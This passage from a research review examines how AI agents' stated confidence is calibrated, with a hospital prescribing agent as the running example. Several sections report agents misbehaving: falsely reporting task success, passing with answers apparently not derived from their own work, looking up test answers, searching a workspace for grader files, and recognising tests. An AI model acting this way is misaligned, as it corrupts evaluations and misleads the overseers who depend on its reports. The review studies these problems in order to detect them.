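Reviewing the finished code didn't help much either. The GPT reviewer predicted 73% success when 35% of the solutions worked, the Gemini reviewer 77% against 22%, and the Claude reviewer 61% against 27%. Their AUROCs were between 0.51 and 0.58. A separate reviewer may lack something the working agent knows, and 100 tasks give imprecise estimates. The two studies therefore don't settle how useful early confidence is in coding.

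### Search and code tools

The kind of tool an agent uses also affects its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt telling it to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The tool was web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. To compare the three settings, they averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all of them.

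| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident when it ran code. Xuan and colleagues suggest this is because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, and the agent treats finding a page as a sign that it has the answer. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, since every search question was factual and every code question was mathematical. Even with code, the model was about 87–89% confident in its wrong answers after training.

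The measure also leaves out the questions that search helps the model get right. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% with trained search. If the model without tools was about 88% confident on all questions, it was overconfident by roughly 0.72, compared with an ECE of 0.53 for the trained search agent. Search can therefore improve calibration overall while making the model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong.

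#### A reward for calibrated confidence

The proposed remedy is to base the training reward on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer. A simple version subtracts the Brier score, the squared error of the stated confidence, from the usual reward. With confidence q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². At zero confidence, both earn 0. If the model's chance of being right is p and it reports q = p, its expected reward is p². Raising that chance from 5% to 15% therefore adds only 0.02 to the expected reward, which gives the model little incentive to improve on hard questions.

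Xuan and colleagues' margin-separated reward keeps a gap between right and wrong answers:

reward if correct = 1 + β1 × (1 − (1 − q)²)

reward if wrong = −β2 × q²

A correct answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, so the same improvement from 5% to 15% gains more than 0.1. But the expected reward is highest at q = pβ1 / (pβ1 + (1 − p)β2), which equals p for every p only when β1 = β2, so training with unequal weights teaches the model to be miscalibrated.

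The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter search agent. SimpleQA Verified was not part of the training data.

| Training reward | Accuracy, Natural Questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Correct answers only, then temperature scaling | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.583 | 0.702 |
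| Simple Brier version | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The simple version gave excellent calibration but halved the accuracy on Natural Questions, probably because the model learned to stop attempting hard questions and report zero confidence. The margin-separated reward avoided this and improved both calibration and ranking.

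The comparison with temperature scaling is weak because Xuan and colleagues set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it. The trained model also remained overconfident. Its Brier score on Natural Questions was 0.303, worse than the 0.248 it would have scored with a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. All the models in the study had 3 to 7 billion parameters and gave short answers.

### Training an agent to predict its own outcome

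Xuan and colleagues' reward scores one confidence against one final answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains the forecast at every step against the eventual outcome of the task. The main experiment uses Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld:

1. The agent attempts each task six times and states a forecast c with every action.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0), and every step in it takes that label.
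3. Each step earns 1 − (c − Y)², plus small rewards for a readable format and for avoiding extreme or identical forecasts. In a failed attempt, a forecast of 0.8 earns 0.36 from the main term and a forecast of 0.2 earns 0.96.
4. Training reinforces steps whose combined reward for outcome and forecast is above the average of the six attempts.

The main term rewards a low Brier score, so it favours forecasts that match the true chance of success. The table compares the untrained agent, four versions of the training and a constant forecast equal to the success rate. The values for the constant forecast are calculated from the published rates.

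| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, all steps | 0.419 | 0.053–0.115 | about 0 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 | 0.054 |
| Brier score, first three steps | 0.229 | 0.137–0.157 | 0.161 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 | 0.50 |
| Success rate of the 10% most confident early steps | 49% | 56–66% | 20% |

Most of the improvement in ECE came from learning how often the agent fails. Before training, its forecasts averaged 0.475, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts run longer. Over all steps, the trained forecasts had only slightly better Brier scores than the constant forecast. The agent also learned to rank steps somewhat better, as shown by the gains in AUROC and in the success rate of its most confident steps. It completed about 20% of tasks both before and after training.

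Hathidara then separated two skills that a single AUROC combines. The trained agent was better at recognising which tasks it would fail. The AUROC of its first forecast, made before any feedback from the environment, rose from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70. The agent did not become clearly better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, except in TextWorld, a set of text-based games, where that skill improved by 0.07 over the first three steps. A nurse could use such a forecast to decide which prescriptions to hand to the agent, but it would be of little use for detecting a prescription that is going wrong. Each result comes from a single training run, so another run might give a different gain.

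### Training confidence or correcting it afterwards

A fitted correction is easy to apply, leaves the agent's work unchanged and needs no access to the model's weights. In Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA data, 25 labelled runs were enough to improve the TC-ECE in about three quarters of repeated trials, and 200 runs did so almost every time. However, the extra labels did not improve the ranking. Correction had the same limit for Kaddour and colleagues' GPT reviewer, where Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01 but could not raise the AUROC above 0.58.

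Training can improve the ranking, but it costs far more and can make the agent less accurate, as the fall from 43% to 22% shows. It also requires control of the model's weights, which a hospital using a commercial model usually doesn't have.

A deployer with access to a model's internal activations can improve the ranking without retraining the agent. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) recorded the activations at each of an agent's actions, averaged them over the run and fitted a small classifier to predict whether the whole task succeeded. A Platt map then turned the classifier's score into a probability. For a 14-billion-parameter coding model, the AUROC was 0.81 on shell commands, 0.84 on database queries and 0.71 on Python. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, the correction from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) that uses token probabilities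 from the whole run, reached 0.74, 0.74 and 0.66. But for a DeepSeek model on shell commands, the classifier scored 0.65 and Holistic Trajectory Calibration scored 0.70. Mammen and colleagues tested the classifier on finished runs, so it may not provide an early warning.

A deployer who can see only the agent's output can still add inputs to the calibration map, such as the step number, which takes no extra work to obtain. In ALFWorld, the step number ranked runs better than the forecasts did. The hospital could fit one map for prescriptions that take the agent few steps and another for those that take many, provided pharmacists have checked enough of the latter. If the hospital or its supplier later trains the agent's confidence, the hospital will have to fit the maps again.

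## Whether benchmark labels and test behaviour can be trusted

Once the hospital has fitted its calibration maps, it will use them on questions that no pharmacist has answered. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The labels are right, so an answer that the benchmark counts as correct really is correct.
2. The agent behaves in the test as it does in use.
3. Confidence relates to correctness in the same way on deployment tasks as on the benchmark.
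4. The deployed agent is the one that the hospital tested.

If all four conditions hold, about 70% of the answers with a corrected confidence of 0.7 will be right on the ward. None of them holds exactly, so a deployer needs to know how large the resulting errors are. Wrong labels and unusual model behaviour during testing can make a map inaccurate even if the benchmark's questions are exactly the ones nurses ask.

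### How wrong labels distort a map

A calibration map reproduces any systematic mistakes in its labels. Let q be the true share of correct answers at some confidence level, a the share of right answers that the labels count as wrong, and b the share of wrong answers that they count as right. The map then learns

learned accuracy = q(1 − a) + (1 − q)b

An answer key that omits acceptable answers raises a, and a lenient judge raises b.

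| True accuracy | Learned if the key rejects a tenth of right answers | Learned if the judge passes a fifth of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 92% |
| 70% | 63% | 76% |
| 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 30% | 27% | 44% |

The faulty key distorts measured accuracy most when the agent is usually right, and the lenient judge distorts it most when the agent is usually wrong. Either can change a deployer's decision. With a penalty of four points for a wrong answer, the deployer should act only if accuracy is above 80%. If the true accuracy is 76%, the lenient judge raises the measured accuracy to 81%, so the deployer acts and loses an average of 0.2 points per answer.

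Testing the map on held-out answers won't reveal the problem, because those answers have the same faulty labels. The map can have an ECE of 0 on them and still be wrong by 9 points. Collecting more labels from the same source doesn't help either. The hospital can instead ask pharmacists to re-mark a sample, estimate a and b from it, and solve the formula for q:

q = (learned accuracy − b) / (1 − a − b)

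With a = 0 and b = 0.2, the correction turns a learned 76% back into 70%. It assumes that a and b are the same at every confidence level, which is doubtful if, for example, confident wording makes a judge more lenient. TrustBench's maps, whose labels came from a small judge, would need at least this kind of audit.

### Answer keys that go out of date

A correct label can also become outdated. SelfAware, a question set from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so an agent that answers India is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how common outdated labels are in five popular benchmarks. They used a language model to identify questions whose answers can change, retrieved current answers from the web, and compared these with the benchmarks' answers and with responses from eight models. The table gives the results for July 19, 2025.

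| Benchmark | Year | Outdated answers | GPT-4o-mini's responses that were current but marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

All these percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions, so the share of outdated answers in each full benchmark is lower. The other seven models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, had between 8% and 22% of their responses marked wrong because the answer key was outdated. All eight models date from 2023 or 2024. A current agent with web search would probably find the new answer more often, and so be marked wrong more often.

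These figures are shares of all responses, while a is a share of the correct ones, so the effect on a calibration map is larger than the figures themselves. If GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 60% of the time-sensitive items in Natural Questions, the key would have rejected 40% of its correct answers.

The estimated share of outdated labels may be too high. When people reviewed 105 of the retrieved answers, 89.5% matched the evidence. If every retrieval error made a current label look outdated, the true share for Natural Questions would be about 15% instead of 24%. The 64% for BoolQ is also odd, because its questions are yes/no and random answers would disagree with only about half of the labels.

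Outdated labels also reward outdated answers. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and the passage may be as dated as the label. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than with the labels when it did not see the passages, but 12.2 points less often than with the labels when it did. A calibration map fitted on such labels would raise confidence in outdated information. The hospital can avoid this by dating every label and rechecking it against the formulary before each fitting.

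### Recorded successes that do not hold up

For longer tasks, the label usually comes from a program that inspects the agent's finished work. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined whether such labels can be trusted. They applied four checks to runs recorded as passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Five agents attempted each benchmark. A pass can fail several checks, so it may be counted in more than one row.

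| Result of the check | Agents' Last Exam, 84 passes | Terminal-Bench, 180 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running the grader does not confirm the pass | 34 | 24 |
| No trace of how the agent obtained the answer | 31 | 19 |
| The agent's final report is seriously false | 7 | 12 |
| The result changes over five runs | 20 | 68 |
| The pass clears all four checks | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

The low totals in the last row overstate the problem for calibration, because only some of these failures are label errors. If an agent completes a task in half of its runs, a single run is labelled 1 or 0, and either label is correct for that run. Over many such tasks the labels average about 0.5, so an agent that states 0.5 is calibrated. Fitting a calibration map on one run per task therefore adds noise but no bias. Bias appears if the evaluator keeps only the best of several runs.

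An agent can also pass with a correct answer that can't be traced to any computation. A check for such passes tries to trace each value to code the agent ran or material it read, and a model judge votes on unclear cases. On Agents' Last Exam, the check flagged 49 of 97 runs by GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 97 by Claude Opus 5. Sediqin and colleagues confirmed all 49 by hand, but a flag doesn't prove cheating, since an agent that worked out a value in its reasoning without running code might also be flagged. If the agent had remembered the answer, its success would be weak evidence that it could do new tasks.

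The clearest label errors appeared when the team reran the benchmark's own grader on the saved output. On Agents' Last Exam, each agent had 15 to 24 recorded passes, and two to nine of them became failures on regrading. One or two recorded failures per agent became passes. (The 34 in the table also includes tasks whose grader could not run offline.) If a quarter of the recorded passes at some confidence level are false, a recorded success rate of 80% is really 60%.

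The agent's own report is an even worse source of labels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 falsely reported success on 55 of 97 tasks and Claude Opus 5 did so on 17, though about half of Sonnet's false reports were milder overstatements. If a hospital counted prescriptions as correct because the agent reported finishing them, it would fit a badly overconfident calibration map.

### Tasks with exactly known probabilities

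Even a correct label is only a 1 or a 0, but confidence should match a probability, which nobody can observe. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using invented worlds in which the probability can be calculated. Each world has fixed rules and known odds. A program draws a case, derives the outcome, and writes a memo that reveals only part of the information. The true probability of the outcome given the memo is the total probability of the hidden states that fit the memo and lead to that outcome, divided by the total probability of all hidden states that fit the memo.

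One of the three worlds concerns an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. The worker labels each report with 16 random letters, and half the time it puts the secret letter at a fixed position among them. An auditor knows only that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and finds an h at that position. If the worker is leaking, the chance of an h there is 1/8. If not, it is 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

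(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 ≈ 0.76

An evaluator can compare a model's stated probability with this value directly, without bins or a large sample. Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true probability p and a stated probability c is

KL = p ln(p / c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − c))

It is 0 when c = p. In the example, stating 0.9 gives about 0.08 and stating 0.5 gives about 0.15.

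Known probabilities also make it possible to detect an agent that has seen the answers. In the hardest version of the leak world, an agent that reads only the memo can expect to be right at most 85.5% of the time. Agents with access to the test labels could reach 100%, often by looking up the answers. When the team scored the same predictions against the true probabilities, average accuracy fell below the best attainable level. Ordinary benchmarks have no known accuracy limit to compare scores with, which is one reason to keep their questions private, as AA-Omniscience does.

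The benchmark can also test the measures of calibration. Dai and colleagues applied a measure of the largest calibration error in any subgroup to the true probabilities. The measured error was above zero at every sample size, although the real error was zero, so a small measured error is compatible with perfect calibration.

ProbabilityBench solves the problem of wrong labels only within its invented worlds. In those worlds, the memos use fixed phrases and the models predict uncertain events from examples. At the hospital, the right dose for a child is already settled, and the uncertainty is whether the agent has found it. ProbabilityBench can therefore show whether a model can state sensible probabilities and whether a measure works, but it can't provide the hospital's calibration map.

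### Whether models can recognise a test

Correct labels are of little use if the agent acts differently when it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) define evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment. To measure it, they showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from an evaluation. The transcript's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

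The AUROC for ranking test transcripts above real ones ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family had the highest AUROC. However, the scores depended partly on which model had written the transcript, and a set of questions that worked well for one model could lower another's AUROC by as much as 0.08.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested evaluation awareness in 37 open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On prompts that separated format from purpose, the best AUROC was only 0.622, and some models fell to chance. Many of the models had apparently recognised little more than the format of benchmark questions.

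Models may be able to identify most benchmarks by format alone. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 judge whether complete records of its own work came from tests. It labelled 98.9–100% of the runs from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. A calibration benchmark with short factual questions would contain the same clues.

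### Whether recognition changes behaviour

These figures show what models can detect when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards does not reveal whether a model recognised the test while answering. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

Nayan and colleagues changed the wording around 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% with the original wording, 13.2% when the prompt announced that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. If the models had behaved well only for the grader, the two additions should have had opposite effects. The models were sensitive to wording, but this experiment is weak evidence that they behave differently because they are being tested.

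The models that were best at spotting tests changed their compliance least when the wording changed (a rank correlation of −0.79). There is some causal evidence, though, that a model's internal representation of being tested affects its behaviour. When the team altered the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B to push it toward "evaluation" or "deployment", its rate of harmful compliance moved by 7.5 percentage points. The rate rose with the push toward "evaluation", whereas it would have fallen if the model were behaving well just for the test.

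Other results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. It also reports that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests. This is mildly reassuring for a drug-dose benchmark, which tests capability.

### Whether stated confidence changes

None of these experiments measured whether an agent states a different confidence for the same question when it thinks it is being tested. This matters most for a calibration map, but no other study appears to have measured it either. The closest, *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-OSS-20B on the same tasks in different wording. Exam-like wording lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters or more, with little consistent gain in accuracy. In another scenario,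 praise for caution led to more hedging and fewer confident errors, while praise for competence led to shorter and riskier answers.

The study covered only one model, and it counted hedging words instead of asking for a probability. The prompts also openly asked for a different style, so the model may have followed the instructions without believing it was being tested. The cause may not matter to a deployer, since stated confidence changes with the wording of the request either way. According to research cited in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), chat models also state more confidence in their own answer than in an identical one that the prompt attributes to the user.

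A shift in confidence can make a map wrong even if accuracy stays the same. The comparison agent from the worked example was right on 54 of 60 answers at 0.9 and on 12 of 40 at 0.3, so its map leaves both values unchanged. Suppose the agent hedges less on the ward, and half of the answers it would have given at 0.3 it now gives at 0.9. It then gives 80 answers at 0.9, and the map still returns 0.9 for them, but only 60 (75%) are right. The agent is still right on 66% of all answers.

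The hospital could test for such a shift by asking the agent the same 300 questions twice, once as a list of exam questions and once as messages in the nurses' software, with the same request for confidence each time. If the agent's confidence differs between the two, the hospital should fit the map on the answers from the nurses' software.

### Making tests look like use

Developers have begun to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour on ordinary prompts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for Beam, an open-weight model built for coding and reasoning. A model judge counted how often Beam's output mentioned being in a test. On most of the company's safety tests, the rate was about the same as on deployment prompts. It was higher on tests designed to trick the model into breaking its rules, partly because the output sometimes pointed out the trick.

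This comparison can identify obviously artificial tests, but it only partly solves the problem. The deployment prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, so they are a stand-in for Beam's own traffic. Reflection AI also acknowledges that a model can be aware that it is being tested without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could tell test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 for every model. In a separate DNA design test, Beam searched its workspace for files that might contain a grader or the expected answers, which an agent is unlikely to do on a ward. It found nothing useful.

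Williams and colleagues go further and build the test from past ChatGPT conversations. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. On three measures of evaluation awareness, these simulated conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic, far closer than ordinary tests.

The team then used the simulations to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulated setting did not match the real one. Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their tools depend on files and websites that change. The study did not measure confidence. A hospital would also need more precise predictions, since error rates of 5% and 10% call for different decisions.

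The same approach could still improve the hospital's calibration set. The hospital could draw questions at random from those that nurses have already asked, pass them to the agent through the usual software, and have pharmacists label the answers afterwards. The agent's input would contain few signs of a test, and the labels would be as current as the pharmacists' knowledge. The labelling would take up pharmacists' time, because real questions have no answer key.

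## Whether a fitted calibration holds for other tasks and other agents

The hospital fitted its calibration map to one version of one agent answering 300 questions. Nurses will ask other questions, and the supplier will eventually replace the model. Even if the labels are correct and the agent behaves on the ward as it did in the test, the hospital must still assume that confidence relates to correctness in the same way on the ward and that the deployed agent is the one it tested.

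### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases that supplied a map's labels and the cases on which the hospital uses it. It can take three forms:

- A shift in the tasks. Nurses ask a different mix of questions, but the agent's chance of getting any particular question right stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.
- A shift in the base rate, the share of tasks the agent gets right. Right answers still show the same signs of confidence as before, and so do wrong ones, but the proportions of right and wrong answers change. The usual name is label shift.
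- A shift in the relation between confidence and correctness. Answers with the same confidence, to the same kind of question, are right more or less often than before.

A calibration map can become inaccurate when the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent's accuracy on each kind of task stays the same. Suppose the agent states 90% confidence both for doses it looks up, which are right 90% of the time, and for doses it calculates, which are right 50% of the time. If three quarters of the test questions are look-ups and the rest are calculations, 80% of the answers are right, so the map converts 90% to 80%. If three quarters of the questions nurses ask in deployment need a calculation, only 60% of the answers are right, but the map still gives 80%.

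The effect of the base rate is easiest to see with a simple signal, such as a stated confidence above 90%. Throughout the table, 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong answers show the signal.

| Share of all answers that are correct | Correct answers with the signal, per 100 answers | Wrong answers with the signal, per 100 answers | Chance that an answer with the signal is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
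| 90% | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 20% | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 5% | 4 | 19 | 17% |

A calibration map fitted on tasks where half of the answers are correct gives an answer with the signal a probability of 0.8. On tasks where only a fifth are correct, the correct probability is 0.5. The signal's AUROC is 0.80 in both cases, so good ranking on new tasks is no evidence that the probabilities still hold.

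### Holistic Trajectory Calibration

*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, published by a team at Salesforce in January 2026, tests transfer between benchmarks for agents that use tools. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, turns the token probabilities of a finished run into 48 numbers, called features:

- 19 describe how confidence changes during the run.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
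- 10 describe how steady confidence is within and across steps.
- 5 describe the length of the run and how the tokens are spread over its steps.

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of success. With only a few hundred labelled runs, 48 weights could easily fit noise, so the team penalises large weights (regularisation). One version of the penalty shrinks all the weights, while the other sets many of them to zero and keeps 5 to 23 features on average, depending on the benchmark. The results below use this second version, which usually did better.

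The agents worked on up to 500 tasks from each of eight benchmarks and called their tools by writing Python code. A language model graded their answers against the answer key, and its grades matched those of human experts on 90–95% of a sample.

When trained and tested on the same benchmark, the calibrator had an ECE of 0.068 on SimpleQA (versus 0.121 for the agents' stated confidence), 0.102 on GPQA (versus 0.454) and 0.031 on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) (versus 0.656). Its Brier score on HLE was 0.090. A constant confidence of 10% would get the same score if the agent got 10% of the tasks right, so much of the gain on HLE may come from learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

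The team then trained the calibrator on one benchmark and applied it unchanged to others. The table compares these transferred calibrators with ones trained on the target benchmark. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1.

| Trained on | Applied to | ECE, trained on target | ECE, transferred | AUROC, trained on target | AUROC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.082 | 0.070 | 0.729 | 0.732 |
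| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.064 | 0.665 | 0.681 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.102 | 0.304 | 0.706 | 0.629 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.055 | 0.028 | 0.665 | 0.689 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.048 | 0.081 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.031 | 0.504 | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Some transferred calibrators did as well as those trained directly on the target task, while others failed badly. The Salesforce team attributes the failures to differences in reasoning, since MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice and HLE mostly asks for free-form answers. But the calibrator transferred from MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs exactly as well as the one trained on HLE, and only its probabilities were wrong. A base-rate shift would have this effect, and should also cause poor calibration in the opposite direction. A calibrator trained on HLE did have an ECE of 0.690 on MMLU-Pro.

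Results for a different model support this reading. The next table gives the ECE of two calibrators trained on SimpleQA, one for GPT-4.1 agents and one for GPT-4o agents.

| Applied to | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.351 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.069 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.476 |
| GPQA | 0.304 | 0.110 |
| GAIA | 0.327 | 0.118 |
| HLE | 0.389 | 0.112 |

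The pattern is almost reversed. Both models answered questions from the same benchmarks, so similarity between the benchmarks can't explain the reversal. A likely reason is that SimpleQA was easy for the GPT-4.1 agent and hard for the GPT-4o agent, so the GPT-4.1 calibrator suits other easy sets and the GPT-4o calibrator suits other hard ones. A hospital therefore needs a benchmark that covers the right subject and on which its agent succeeds about as often as it will on the ward.

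#### A general calibrator

The team also trained a single calibrator on seven of the benchmarks and applied it to the eighth, GAIA, which has 165 tasks for general assistants. Calibrators trained on one kind of task had an ECE of about 0.26 on GAIA. The calibrator trained on all seven benchmarks had an ECE of 0.118, slightly better than the 0.142 of one trained on GAIA itself.

However, direct training gave the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647). A confidence of 0.5 on every task would have a Brier score of 0.25, so the general calibrator did only slightly better than that. Its advantage in ECE may also be due to chance. With 165 tasks, the standard error of the success rate alone can be almost 4 points, and direct training used at most 132 runs.

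Training on several benchmarks probably helps because the shape of a run indicates how hard the task is. With all seven benchmarks pooled, the five features for length and token counts alone had an AUROC of 0.783. The full method, which uses all 48 features, scored lower than that on six of the seven benchmarks measured separately. The five features can hardly be better than all 48 at spotting a bad run, so they must be partly distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. A calibrator that can do this adjusts for the base rate by itself, as long as the new tasks resemble some it was trained on.

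Less detailed studies also found that calibration gets worse in new domains. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), small models that choose among listed options had an ECE of 0.02–0.04 on familiar data and 0.08–0.17 in new domains, even after fine-tuning and temperature scaling. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no stable gain when it moved a confidence estimator between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

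### Confidence trained on mathematics

Calibration may transfer to new subjects more easily when a model is trained to state better confidence than when a map is fitted to its stated confidence afterwards. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems. Each model states its confidence once before it reasons and again after it answers. The reward for the first statement depends on how close it is to the success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the reward for the second depends on whether the answer just given is right.

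The table gives results for the late statement on mathematics problems held back from training and on three sets of questions from other fields.

| Test questions | Accuracy, 7B | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | Accuracy, 30B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78% | 0.028 | 0.806 | 82% | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 38% | 0.093 | 0.585 | 58% | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 63% | 0.082 | 0.809 | 57% | 0.111 | 0.857 |
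| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.296 | 0.669 | 5% | 0.399 | 0.673 |

The larger model's calibration held up almost perfectly on GPQA, even though its accuracy was 24 points lower than in mathematics. Its confidence must have fallen along with its accuracy, which wouldn't happen if that confidence were just a fixed base rate. On SimpleQA, where the models got only one question in 20 right, their confidence was still far too high. A constant confidence of 0.05 would have had a Brier score of about 0.05 there, compared with 0.163 for the smaller model and 0.214 for the larger one.

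The training still helped a great deal. Models rewarded only for correct answers had an ECE of 0.789 and 0.942 on SimpleQA. But a good result in mathematics didn't show how well a method would do elsewhere. Finlay and colleagues also trained a version with the two rewards swapped. For the smaller model, this version had a slightly lower ECE in mathematics, 0.024 against 0.028, and a much higher one on SimpleQA, 0.529 against 0.296. A hospital comparing two suppliers' calibration figures from the same benchmark could easily pick the one that does worse on the ward. (The mathematics results are also a little flattering, because the team used the same problems to choose which stage of training to report.)

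### What a gap in accuracy can show

Because a changed base rate can badly distort calibration, a deployer might simply check whether the agent is about as accurate on the ward as it was on the benchmark. *Shared Doubt* (2026) offers some support for this. It moved a confidence estimator between languages and found that calibration carried over best where the model's accuracy was similar in both.

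Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the check isn't enough. In their example, half the answers have a score of 0.25 and half have a score of 0.75, both on the benchmark and in each of two possible deployments.

| Setting | Correct at a score of 0.25 | Correct at a score of 0.75 | Overall accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
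| Deployment A | 25% | 75% | 50% | 0 |
| Deployment B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 0.5 |

Both deployments have the same accuracy as the benchmark, so overall accuracy can't show that the relation between confidence and correctness has reversed in deployment B.

Lower accuracy can still show that a calibration map has failed, because the calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy. If the corrected confidence averages 0.80 on the ward and 65% of the answers are right, the error is at least 0.15. But if average confidence has also fallen to 0.65, the lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the map has failed. Confidence largely fell with accuracy in this way for the larger CALIBER model on GPQA.

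#### The audit of recalibrated judges

Afrin and Shihab then measured how well accuracy gaps predict failure in practice. They studied model judges, which state the probability that another model's answer is correct, given the question and a reference answer. The 13 judges rated 40 answers in each of eight domains, including mathematics, code and summaries. For each judge, they fitted a calibration map in one domain and applied it in another. Including a second set of answers from a different model, they tested 1,176 transfers.

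In the 448 main transfers, the accuracy gap correlated at only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) with the change in Brier score from a transferred Platt map. With the second set of answers, the correlation was 0.09. The error of the judge's raw confidence on 16 labelled answers from the new domain predicted the outcome better. This is consistent with *Shared Doubt*, because moving between languages leaves the task much the same and may change mainly the base rate, whereas mathematics and summaries differ in many ways.

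The team also turned the lower bound on calibration error into a formal test that rejects a map only when the error must exceed 0.10. In simulations, the test never rejected a map wrongly, but with 1,024 labelled answers from the new domain it detected only 13% of the bad maps, so a map that passes could still be very poor.

Each transfer in the audit used a few dozen answers from very small models, so individual results are noisy. The judges also rated other models' work and could see a reference answer, which the nurse's agent doesn't have. The proof applies to any confidence score.

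### Other agents

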